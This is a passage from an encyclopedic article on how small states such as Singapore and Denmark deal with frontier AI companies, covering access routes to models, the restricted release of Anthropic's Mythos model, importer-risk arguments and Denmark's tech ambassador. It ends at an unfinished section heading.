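# How small states conduct diplomacy with the companies that build frontier AI

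## What are small states, frontier AI developers and diplomatic channels?

In small-state diplomacy with AI developers, countries with few inhabitants and little market power try to maintain lasting relations with the private companies that train the most capable AI models. These models can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they cost so much to train that only a handful of companies do it. The companies decide who may use a model, when and at what price. Most governments have no such company on their territory. Some have responded by sending envoys to the developers, signing agreements with them and asking for early access to new models, much as they would deal with a foreign power.

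### Small states and middle powers

There is no agreed definition of a small state, but population is the usual measure. The World Bank's *Small States Update* (2025) gives the bank's formal limit as 1.5 million people, but applies the term to all 50 members of its Small States Forum, including ten that are above the limit but have similar development problems. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore helped to found in 1992, admits countries of up to ten million. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Small States*, counts 108 members, more than half of the UN. Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist who works on small states, reports that most studies in politics and economics put the limit at 10 or 15 million, while others set it as low as one million.

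One problem with these population limits is that nothing in particular changes at any of them. Han (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Population Thresholds And Classification Stability*, tested the World Bank's limit of 1.5 million people on data from emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2024. Economic volatility and openness to trade both declined smoothly as population rose, with no jump at that limit or at any other size. Han concludes that the limit is an administrative convenience, and warns that a routine revision of population estimates can push a country across it when nothing in the country has changed.

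Organisations also make exceptions to their own limits. The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, uses 1.5 million as well but makes five exceptions. According to The Round Table's *Samoa Diary Three*, one of the five is Papua New Guinea, with over ten million people, while Singapore, with over six million, does not count as small there. Papua New Guinea also helped to launch the UN forum and has since outgrown its limit. It can stay because the forum never asks a member to leave, as Shanmugam (2012), then Singapore's foreign minister, explained in *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law*.

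For relations with AI companies, a population limit of ten million is more useful than one of 1.5 million, which would exclude Singapore and Denmark, two of the most active states in this field. Population is still a rough proxy. Companies notice the size of the market a government can open or close to them, and a rich country of six million may matter more to their sales than a poor one of nine million.

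"Middle power" usually refers to a country's influence rather than its population, so a small state can also be a middle power. *Small States Reconsidered*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes five classes of state, from superpowers to the tiniest states, with middle powers one class above small states. The *2025 Asia Power Index Key Findings Report*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores countries on their capacity to shape and respond to their surroundings, and classes those with at least 10 points but fewer than 40 as middle powers. Singapore, which founded the Forum of Small States, falls within that range, with 26.9 points and eighth place in Asia on the institute's 2026 scale.

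*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) narrows the term further, defining an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Its twenty cases include Singapore and Switzerland alongside India and Japan. Findings about AI middle powers may therefore not always apply to small states. India and Singapore both lack a frontier developer, but India can offer companies a billion potential users.

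### Frontier developers and their home governments

Frontier AI means models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category when more capable ones are released. Lawmakers prefer a measurable threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations used in training. France and Canada come close to having frontier developers. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues found that both companies were below California's threshold, based on outside estimates of computing power as of July 2026.

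As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are some months behind. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London, but its parent company is American, and the study by Schwab and colleagues does not count the United Kingdom as the home of a frontier developer.

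The home government is the one whose law binds the developer, in practice Washington or Beijing. It can order a company to hand over information, or require a licence before a model goes to foreigners. A small state can tax local sales and ban a product on its own territory, but it has no comparable say over what a company trains or whom the company chooses to serve. Schwab and colleagues put this a little too strongly when they describe a small state as facing "companies it cannot license or tax".

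### Ways to reach a model

A state's access to a model can range from a chatbot account to a complete copy on the state's own computers. These kinds of access differ in what the state receives and in what the developer can still do afterwards.

| Route | What the state gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Public subscription | Officials use the finished product on the same terms as any other customer | Control of the model, the price and the terms; it can close an account |
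| Paid programming interface (API) | The state's own software sends requests to the model and receives answers, so a ministry can build a service on top of it | The model itself, and the power to suspend access or retire a version |
| In-country hosting | The model runs in a data centre inside the state, which keeps sensitive data at home | Usually the licence, the updates and control of the trained parameters |
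| Restricted release | Use of a model that the developer gives only to chosen partners, for example because it is good at finding security flaws | The choice of partners |
| Testing before release | A public body, often an AI safety institute, examines the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Decisions on how long the testers have, how much they see and what happens to their findings |
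| Downloaded weights | The trained parameters, which the state can run and modify on its own machines | Licence terms, but no means of switching the copy off |

Hosting a model in-country puts the servers and data under local law but leaves the state dependent on the developer, which may still be able to withhold the next version. A model that nobody updates falls behind within months. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, quotes a worried AI developer in the region who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Downloading a model's weights protects against this directly, but the state then needs its own chips, electricity and engineers. In December 2026, the best models available for download are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

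A government can buy a subscription or an API account with a credit card or an ordinary tender. But developers choose their partners for restricted releases and pre-release testing, and money alone may not be enough to be chosen. A state that wants either kind of access has to persuade someone to grant it, and such persuasion is a large part of diplomats' work.

### What diplomacy does, and for whom

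Diplomacy is the conduct of business between states through official representatives. Its oldest rule is that messengers must be protected. In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a 2009 introduction written for the UN, Eileen Denza traces this rule to ancient peoples who wanted to deal with one another by means other than conquest, because nobody could arrange a truce unless the herald could pass safely. By 1648, permanent missions were the normal channel between European rulers. In 1961, delegates from 81 states met in Vienna and turned these customs into a treaty, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which almost every state has since joined.

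Under the Convention, an embassy represents the sending state, negotiates with the host government, and observes and reports on conditions in the host country. It also protects the sending state's interests and its nationals, for instance when the police detain a citizen, and it promotes friendly relations. So that the embassy can do this work, the host's police may not enter it without consent or open the diplomatic bag, and the host's courts may not try a diplomat for a crime unless the sending state waives immunity. Denza considers secure communication with the home capital probably the most essential protection.

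States follow these rules, even though no world police force enforces them, because every state both sends and receives diplomats. A state's own diplomats abroad are, as Denza puts it, "in a sense hostages" to how it treats the diplomats it receives.

The Convention covers only relations between sovereign states. A company cannot join it, and so cannot open an embassy. Employees whom a developer sends to a small state have no immunity there and are subject to the local courts, like other foreign residents. A company also has no duty to receive an envoy. Neither does a state, since diplomatic relations rest on mutual consent, but a government that turned away all foreign diplomats would soon have none of its own abroad. A company that ignores a small state's envoy risks losing some goodwill and perhaps some sales. If a small state posts a diplomat to San Francisco to deal with AI companies,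 any immunity the diplomat has comes from the United States government.

How much of an embassy's work can such an envoy do?

Observing and reporting is the diplomatic function that carries over best to dealings with companies. Someone who regularly meets a developer's staff can learn which products are coming, which countries the company is thinking of expanding to and what worries its safety researchers, and can explain this to ministers at home. But they have fewer sources than a diplomat in a foreign capital, who can follow parliament, read the opposition press and talk to officials who disagree with one another. A private company has no equivalent of a parliament, and its employees usually sign confidentiality agreements.

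Diplomatic representation carries over to companies in a reduced form. An envoy can speak for the whole government, which is useful to a company that would otherwise hear from several ministries separately, but the envoy competes with large customers and investors for the company's attention. Envoys can also negotiate, but the result is a contract or a memorandum of understanding, never a treaty, and the legal weight of such documents varies.

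The diplomatic function of protecting nationals applies poorly to companies, which do not imprison people or issue visas. But a company can lock a hospital out of its account or leak citizens' data. An envoy can raise such a case with the company's management, but has no right to an answer. Citizens have stronger remedies through their own country's courts and regulators, provided the company has something there that a court can reach.

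Diplomatic immunities have no counterpart in dealings with developers. An embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are, but a document that a government gives a developer becomes a company record, and a court in the developer's home country can order the company to produce it. A small state should consider this risk before sharing details of its cyber security weaknesses with a developer in the hope of getting help.

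Reciprocity is missing as well, and some analysts think its absence undermines the idea of diplomacy with companies. Samantha Khoo, in a March 2026 article on Malaysia, argues that technology companies are not bound by treaties or diplomatic conventions and act mainly on commercial motives, so diplomatic signals and political pressure have little effect on them. On this view, governments influence companies by making rules. Khoo's main example is the European Union, whose data protection law changed the behaviour of companies worldwide because they wanted to keep their European customers. A country of five million has much less leverage than a market of that size, and Khoo accordingly advises smaller countries to form coalitions and take part in setting standards.

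Other scholars use a wider notion of diplomacy, in which companies are ordinary participants. In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) describe "tech diplomacy" as a practice that involves at least states and technology companies meeting, and may also include international organisations, scientists and civil society. They count over two dozen countries that have appointed tech diplomats since Denmark first did so in 2017. Their account and Khoo's both include dealings with companies and with the bodies that set technical rules, but differ over how much a government can get by talking to a company directly.

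### Diplomacy, procurement, investment promotion and regulation

Much of what governments announce as partnerships with AI companies is not usefully called diplomacy, because the government may be buying something, attracting an investor or enforcing a law, and each of these works differently.

In procurement, a ministry pays a company for a service and deals with its sales department. A contract sets out what happens if either side fails to deliver, and the state has the rights of a customer for as long as it pays.

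In investment promotion, money flows from the company to the country. An economic agency offers land, favourable tax treatment, skilled workers or quick permits in the hope that the company will build offices and data centres. According to RSIS, as of mid-2025 Google had committed over US$850 million to Singapore, and Amazon's cloud business was investing a further S$12 billion (about US$9.4 billion) by 2028. Such investments show that a company considers the country a good place to do business, but they do not entitle the government to early access to a model or to a warning when the company finds a dangerous flaw in one.

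A state can regulate a company without its consent, and the company then has to comply, pay a fine or leave the market. Small and middle-sized states have so far made little use of this power over the developers themselves. Only 22 percent of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues examined were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the European Union required a developer to have its model evaluated.

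Governments use diplomacy when they want something they cannot simply buy, attract or command, and want a continuing relationship that lets them ask again later. It usually gets them information, a chance to be heard and voluntary commitments.

One delegation may do all four in an afternoon, and job titles are a poor guide to who does which. Bjola and Kornprobst note that some tech diplomats, such as Estonia's and Finland's, concentrate on the rules of cyberspace, while Austria's and Israel's mostly build business and investment links with Silicon Valley. Combining these roles can work against the state. An agency trying to attract a company's data centre has a reason to want the state's regulator to keep quiet, and the company's staff will notice if the two disagree. Khoo describes a milder version of this problem in Malaysia, a larger state, where the ministries for digital affairs, communications,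 trade and foreign affairs, the cyber security agency and the central bank all deal with outside partners on technology, often in parallel. Those partners may come away with different ideas of what Malaysia wants.

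## Why would a state deal with a company as it deals with a country?

In *Speech by Kenneth Tiong On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition* (2026), an opposition member of Singapore's parliament asked the government to treat frontier AI developers as a matter of foreign relations. Tiong spoke on 6 May 2026, in a debate about AI and jobs, and declared an interest as a director of a company that makes AI applications. Most of the speech concerned workers, but one part, headed "Companies as Countries", argued for a specific, testable way of dealing with AI suppliers.

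### Tiong's argument and proposals

Tiong said that perhaps three to five companies make the decisions on price, access and deployment that will shape every economy's use of AI. These companies can refuse to serve whole countries. Anthropic blocks requests to its programming interface from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and Tiong had just found on a trip to China that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, did not work there. Tiong said the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI set for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and their choice of customers, therefore affect Singapore's productivity "as directly as any trade agreement". In Tiong's view, Singapore should treat these companies with "the same strategic seriousness" as it treats countries.

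Tiong himself limited the comparison to how much the companies' decisions can affect Singapore's economy. He said the companies are not sovereign, since they lack the durability and legitimacy of states and must still obey the law of their home state.

The comparison is weakest for trade agreements, which commit both sides for years, whereas a developer can change its prices next month. That makes supply from a developer less secure than trade under a treaty, which is a reason for a state to pay attention to it. But large consequences alone don't call for diplomacy, since small states also depend on drug makers and oil traders and mostly just buy from them. Frontier developers are different if there are very few of them and they will refuse a customer who is willing to pay.

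Tiong made four proposals:

1. **Negotiate access at state level.** If agents become more expensive, the government should buy licences in bulk for all citizens, as it secures energy supplies, and accept a permanently higher bill.
2. **Trade on infrastructure.** Singapore lacks abundant energy and has no frontier model, but it builds good data centres and is among the leaders in reusing water, which is scarce in parts of South-East Asia where companies want to build. It could offer to be their partner across the region and ask for access, better prices and a local presence in return.
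3. **Attract real technical offices.** American internet companies mostly opened sales offices in the 2010s. Tiong wants development teams, and wants officials to concentrate on frontier developers instead of AI companies in general.
4. **Get Singaporeans into the laboratories.** The government should ask those who already work there how they got hired, and pass the answers on to students and researchers.

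Only the second of these proposals is the kind of deal diplomats negotiate. Buying a bulk licence is procurement on a very large scale, attracting technical offices is investment promotion, and the fourth proposal resembles a careers service, although nationals working at a developer would also be useful contacts for an envoy.

The first proposal depends on prices going up. *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (The Online Citizen, 2026) summarises an essay of 14 May in which Tiong compared AI subscriptions to the rides that taxi apps sold at a loss until they had won the market. So far the price per unit has fallen. In April, Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which developers bill) for its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. It now charges $8 for a more capable successor. But the total bill can still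 rise, because an agent that works all night uses a great many tokens. Tiong called this an empirical question, and it is still unsettled.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

A month before Tiong's speech, Anthropic had turned away willing customers, and governments everywhere noticed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a statement of 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company would not put on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Someone who finds such a flaw can fix it or use it to break in. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the second use, so it gave the model to defenders first.

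The statement named eleven partners besides Anthropic, all of them American. Most are large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network supplier Cisco. The others are two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the statement did not name them. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, so others were not left out for lack of money.

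Even the United States government had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that several agencies wanted the model and that the White House was discussing terms with the company, which was then in a feud with the Pentagon. Britain, a larger state, did well early on, when its AI Security Institute received the model and published an evaluation in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

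Banks in the euro area had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos. On 21 April, Reuters reported, citing sources, that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). The same day, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, asked that all relevant institutions get access, to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Eight days later, the central bank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, told Reinhard Becker of Reuters that European banks still had no access and that he wanted governments to make "an official request".

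Small states were in no better position. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East notes that a Singaporean minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access. The Swiss financial regulator, however, worried that uncontrolled availability of such models would itself be a risk to the financial system. A small state may thus want a developer to restrict access to a model but make an exception for that state.

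On 7 April, Anthropic chose who would get access to Mythos with no government mandate and no international oversight, as the magazine UN Today complained. This fits Tiong's premise well. But by the end of the month, the White House had told Anthropic that it opposed admitting about 70 more companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this opposition to the danger of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without slowing down the government's own work. Anthropic disagreed, replying that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). From then on, Anthropic still drew up the list, but Washington had a say in its length.

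On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. No small state's tax office or power grid serves nearly that many people. By this standard, a small state benefits mainly through its software suppliers or through international bodies. NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency were reportedly among the organisations added (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Both serve small states such as Denmark and Estonia, but Singapore belongs to neither.

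### States as importers of AI

Early in 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *Import Imperatives* that countries without a frontier developer should plan as importers of AI. He writes about middle powers, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to small states.

Leicht first argues that companies using weaker AI lose business to foreign rivals with better systems. Ministries receive more AI-written filings and legal challenges than they can process without comparable tools, and criminals and hostile states will attack with the best models they can get. Only the United States and China have the capital, energy, chips and talent to build such models, so other countries have to import them. They now do so through downloadable models, API accounts and consumer subscriptions. He thinks these channels are too weak for something so important,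 because customers can rarely enforce the conditions of access and the developers are young companies that keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover their own use and set conditions for private companies' contracts.

Importers face three risks in Leicht's account, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | What reduces it |
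|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises its prices or sells a weaker version | A predatory software company | Software that lets the customer change models easily |
| The supplier rations access, perhaps to keep chips for its own training runs | The oil cartel OPEC | Several suppliers and hosting locations, and more computing power at home |
| The supplier or its government cuts the country off | Russia | Secure data centres for vital uses, and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback |

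A country can store oil against the second and third risks, but it cannot stockpile AI in the same way.

In *Cut Off*, written after the Mythos release, Leicht argues that being an interested buyer will not count for much with frontier AI companies. Software companies welcomed buyers of every size because an extra copy of an office program costs almost nothing to make. But each answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips, so a new customer competes for them with existing ones. This weakens the position of countries whose main asset is a few million prosperous customers.

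He may overstate it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst and sometimes Leicht's co-author, points out in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026) that developers earn their money in the few months when a new model is both ahead of its rivals and widely available. Ball adds that investors in data centres are counting on a global market. If so, a developer will normally be glad to sell to Singapore, and the state needs special arrangements mainly when a model is not on general sale or chips run short.

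### Office work and cyber defence

Singapore's digital ministry says that the uses that benefit from frontier access make up a small share of demand (MDDI, 2026). Yadav goes further and considers Chinese open-weight models, despite their lag, good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, but their advice assumes that these countries can get access to it.

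Leicht replies in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that some activities, such as cyber defence and financial trading, set one AI against another. No fixed level of quality is "good enough" for these, because how good a system needs to be depends on how good the opponent's is.

That is persuasive for these activities, but judging by Anthropic's current models, they seem to be a fairly narrow group. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model of that name, which only vetted users receive, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. They differ where Fable's safeguards intervene, chiefly in cyber security and biology. A ministry that wants help with correspondence loses nothing by using Fable, and it could also use another supplier. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 scored 53.9 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4. A better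 model makes more difference in security work. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent and its predecessor 78.3, so a defender with the older version would miss about twice as many.

Exclusion does less harm than these figures suggest when the flaw is in widely used software. If Microsoft fixes Windows, users in Singapore get the update too. But an excluded state cannot use the model to search its own code, such as its tax software, its identity system or the programs that run its banks. Theurer complained that the German banks could not "test which vulnerabilities [the model] is capable of identifying". He was describing a risk and did not report an attack that earlier access would have prevented.

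For office work, ordinary procurement is enough, provided the state avoids being locked in to one supplier. The Korea Times (2026) argues for using several models, because restricting one has little effect on an organisation that can easily switch to another. Banks outside the United States responded to the American restrictions of June 2026 by looking for additional suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* (Risk.net).

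Procurement fails when the product is not for sale, as was the case with Mythos in April. Since October, however, governments have been able to get much of this access through a routine application. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. The company aims to decide within two days on applications for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as finding flaws and responding to incidents. Government teams that test their own systems by attacking them can apply for the second tier, where the target is two weeks. Only the highest tier, for dangerous tests on systems such as power grids, requires an in-depth review, which Anthropic conducts with the US government. The company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

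In April a German central banker was calling for an official request, and six months later a security team could fill in a form. For this kind of model, diplomacy could have made a difference only briefly. Another such period may well come, since Anthropic expects future models to cross similar thresholds in other fields.

Regulation helps less with access, since a government can hardly make a foreign company sell a model it has decided to withhold. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* describes how Anthropic briefed European Commission officials on Mythos while they were still looking for a way to let European banks test their defences with it. Chatham House reports that the EU had an offer of access by early June, after talks. The EU's regulatory power and its market, one of the world's largest, may have helped in those talks, and a small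 state would have neither.

### Companies under another government's law

Theurer urged European governments to approach Anthropic, "or rather the United States". If Washington can overrule a developer, a small state might do better to spend its limited diplomatic effort on the US government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts an example from 12 June 2026, when the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models.

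In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht gives two reasons for dealing with the companies. First, agreements with Washington tend to spread into other subjects. A technology deal between the United States and Britain ran into trouble when the American side brought up food safety standards. Second, a developer that has a data centre in a country and has promised it the same models as the American market has its own reason to lobby Washington for an exemption.

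Leicht claims this only for ordinary commercial access. For something like Project Glasswing, he says, foreign companies would also have to meet security standards that would probably come from the US government and cover their ties to China. That would be awkward for Singapore, which needs good relations with both powers. The June order made him more doubtful. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", though he still considers access deals the best available option.

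For the most sensitive models, then, a relationship with the company cannot replace one with its home government. The objection is weaker for licence prices, the location of an engineering office or the hiring of Singaporeans. The US government takes little interest in most of these, and the company can decide them itself.

### Whether diplomacy gives companies too much standing

The objection that states cannot legitimately treat companies as countries is older than frontier AI. When Denmark created the first post of tech ambassador in 2017, its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, called the technology giants "a new kind of nation". *Denmark's Digital Ambassador*, an early comment from the Hertie School, a German university, answered that corporations are not states and that treating them as states invites undue influence on policy. *The Ghost in the Machine of Modern Diplomacy* (Oxford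 Political Review, 2026) is harsher, saying the appointment now "looks more like capitulation".

Denmark's later tech ambassador accepts part of this. In Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador*, the ambassador says that companies lack a country's legitimacy, since citizens can't elect them or vote them out, but that they still shape markets and democracy. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at*, similarly writes that private companies already set priorities in world politics, whether or not governments adjust to it. On this view, a state sends an envoy in response to influence the company already has.

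This is a fair answer to the charge that diplomacy turns companies into something like states. A meeting with an ambassador gives Anthropic no immunity or treaty rights. Tiong also claims less than Samuelsen, asking for serious attention to the companies without calling them nations.

The worry about undue influence is harder to answer. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A government that relies on a developer's goodwill may avoid such disputes even if no one threatens it. Voters would find that hard to detect, because the government would concede by not proposing a rule.

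How serious this is depends on what the state asks for. A cyber security agency that wants to check its own code with a new model has little to give in return. Tiong's larger bargain, in which Singapore builds infrastructure in exchange for access and better prices, could tie up public money, land and electricity for many years. During that time, the same government would still be regulating and taxing the company.

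## Who conducts these relations, and how?

Denmark, a country of about six million people, has the longest record of diplomacy with technology companies. It appointed a tech ambassador in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, so most of that record concerns Google, Facebook and similar companies. That record is still the best evidence of what a small state can get from such a post.

### Denmark's tech ambassador

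Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the post at a conference in Copenhagen early in 2017. He argued that the largest technology companies affected Denmark as much as whole states did, according to USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*. WGBH's *Denmark's foreign service will soon send an ambassador to the tech world* (2017) reports that he also compared their economic size with that of states. Denmark made tech diplomacy one of its five foreign policy priorities, according to Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017).

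The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, was a career diplomat who had served in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Indonesia. In *Diplomacy in the Digital Age* (2020), an insiders' account in The Hague Journal of Diplomacy, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard call the problem they set out to solve a "diplomatic deficit". Technology was moving faster than foreign ministries could follow, and companies had gained influence that the diplomatic service was not built to handle.

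Klynge had a global mandate to represent the Danish government to the companies and to tell Danish ministries about coming developments. The ministries could also ask the ambassador to raise a point with a company, according to the Internet Health Report. In The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark’s First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls* (2018), Klynge said commercial work took up only 5 or 10 percent of working time and compared the rest to what any embassy does, gathering information and sending it home.

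In May 2018 the team had about a dozen people in Silicon Valley, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, and was setting up in Nairobi. It seems to have shrunk since then. *Fieldnotes from the Bay* (Eggeling, 2024) describes a visit that spring to the Palo Alto office, which had five diplomats and two interns. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of staff, but the foreign ministry now lists only two offices, in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen.

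### Getting past the public-affairs staff

Klynge hoped for a dialogue with the heads of the companies and mostly didn't get one. Eight months into the job, the ambassador told the Mountain View Voice (*Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, 2018) that some companies had been "very, very difficult to get access to". At first Klynge took care not to sound like a regulator. When that failed, Klynge spoke more sharply in public.

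Executives at some companies were easier to reach than at others. Klynge said Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was easy to reach. But The New York Times reported in 2019 that after two years as ambassador, Klynge had never met Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google or Tim Cook of Apple. The newspaper added that fewer than 0.3 percent of Facebook's users lived in Denmark.

An envoy who cannot see the head of a company usually meets its public-affairs staff, who represent it to governments. They can explain company policy and pass on complaints, but they don't decide when a product comes out or what it can do. Klynge told VentureBeat in 2019 that the team had to learn how to "penetrate" the companies far enough to have "a strategic political discussion".

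Part of the difficulty was cultural. For their first visit to Google, Klynge and a deputy left off their ties to look casual, then met an employee in shorts, flip-flops and an old Metallica T-shirt. Bjola and Kornprobst argue that diplomats are generalists and software developers are specialists, and that nobody should assume the two can talk meaningfully without some shared knowledge.

*Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a policy brief from about 2021 by the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), harshly criticises this first phase. It argues that the companies did not want diplomatic relations, that the lack of access to their leaders damaged the whole effort, and that the original aims were far too broad for a foreign service of Denmark's reach. It advises the ministry to stop trying to change companies by talking to their leaders and to focus on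 a single priority, inequality made worse by technology, which Denmark could pursue through its existing aid programmes, the EU and the UN.

Access did improve, though perhaps not because of diplomacy. Danish diplomats told Eggeling that the turning point was Zuckerberg's first appearance before the US Congress, in 2018, which showed that the industry was not immune to political trouble. Klynge also attributed the companies' greater openness to scandals, and expected outside pressure to bring further change. If they are right, how well a company receives a small state's envoy depends partly on how much trouble the company is in elsewhere.

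Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, who succeeded Klynge in 2020, is more positive in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Updating diplomacy*. The ambassador writes that getting access to the right people at headquarters takes time and effort, but is well worth it when a government needs to solve a specific problem with a company. The ambassador adds that an envoy must have something to offer, and that the companies do want to understand governments' concerns. These are plausible lessons from someone who has done the job, but the ambassador gives no example of a problem solved this way.

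### Results and meetings

In 2021 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a three-year strategy with 21 performance indicators, so outsiders can check some of what it has done. The ministry's *Democracy* reports on seven of them for 2021 to 2023. Denmark delivered policy proposals to the EU and to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. It set up a dialogue with ten European technology companies, and a partnership with companies, NGOs and other countries to monitor digitally driven violence. It also helped put responsible technology on the agenda of the UN Human Rights Council. None of the seven entries mentions a product, price or policy that a company changed because Denmark asked.

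The ministry makes larger claims in its *Strategy for Tech Diplomacy* (2024), and they are of uneven quality:

| Claimed result | What there is to show | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark led the push for EU digital diplomacy | Support from all 27 member states; an EU office in San Francisco | Governments |
| NATO pays more attention to new technology | A NATO accelerator programme for quantum technology, located in Denmark | Governments |
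| Tech for Democracy, a Danish-led initiative | More than 200 partners, a public pledge and over ten working coalitions | Governments, companies and civil society, all voluntarily |
| More exchange with companies about cyber threats and disinformation | "Targeted working initiatives" and partnerships, without details | Companies and governments |

The best-documented results are agreements among governments, which are ordinary diplomacy on a new subject. There is little evidence of influence on companies. Some of that evidence may be impossible to publish, for instance if a company answered a Danish security agency faster because the agency knew whom to call. But without it, taxpayers cannot tell whether meetings with companies achieved anything.

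Klynge measured success by how many countries and companies joined the conversation, because Denmark would "never win the fight with the big tech companies" alone. By that measure the post has done well, since many other countries have followed Denmark's example.

### The post's work on AI

In the 2024 strategy, the ministry made AI and quantum technology its two priorities. It planned to hire a specialist who could explain AI's consequences for foreign and security policy, and to pursue Danish aims in international bodies and through dialogue with "the leading companies in the field". It did not name those companies. The strategy also has a map of the world's 30 largest technology companies by stock-market value. The ministry added ByteDance and Huawei, two Chinese companies that were not publicly traded, but left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were also private at the time. A year and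 a half after ChatGPT's release, the ministry apparently still thought of the technology industry mainly as the large companies of the 2010s.

According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, AI governance now comes first among the subjects that Denmark's tech diplomacy staff handle daily. They raise Danish concerns with companies and try to influence technology policy in the EU, NATO and the UN. The ministry's account does not mention early access to a model, an agreement with a frontier developer or a role in testing.

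EU membership explains part of this. Jovan Kurbalija, who directs DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats, told Euronews in 2024 that Denmark "cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies", because that is the EU's responsibility, though he thought member states had more freedom in cyber security. A Danish envoy who wants an AI rule changed therefore has to persuade the EU first. Singapore and Switzerland can negotiate for themselves, but without the leverage of the EU's market.

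Outside assessments of Denmark's AI diplomacy are unenthusiastic. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, concludes that Denmark has concentrated on using AI in its own public sector and "has made limited efforts internationally". The study covers Danish AI policy as a whole and warns that it is too early for a proper evaluation. Kurbalija's colleague Pavlina Ittelson said in 2024 that the content of Denmark's tech diplomacy was "all cyber now". She exaggerated, since much of the strategy deals with AI and quantum technology, but cyber security is where a national envoy from an EU country has the most room to act.

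### Other ways to organise the work

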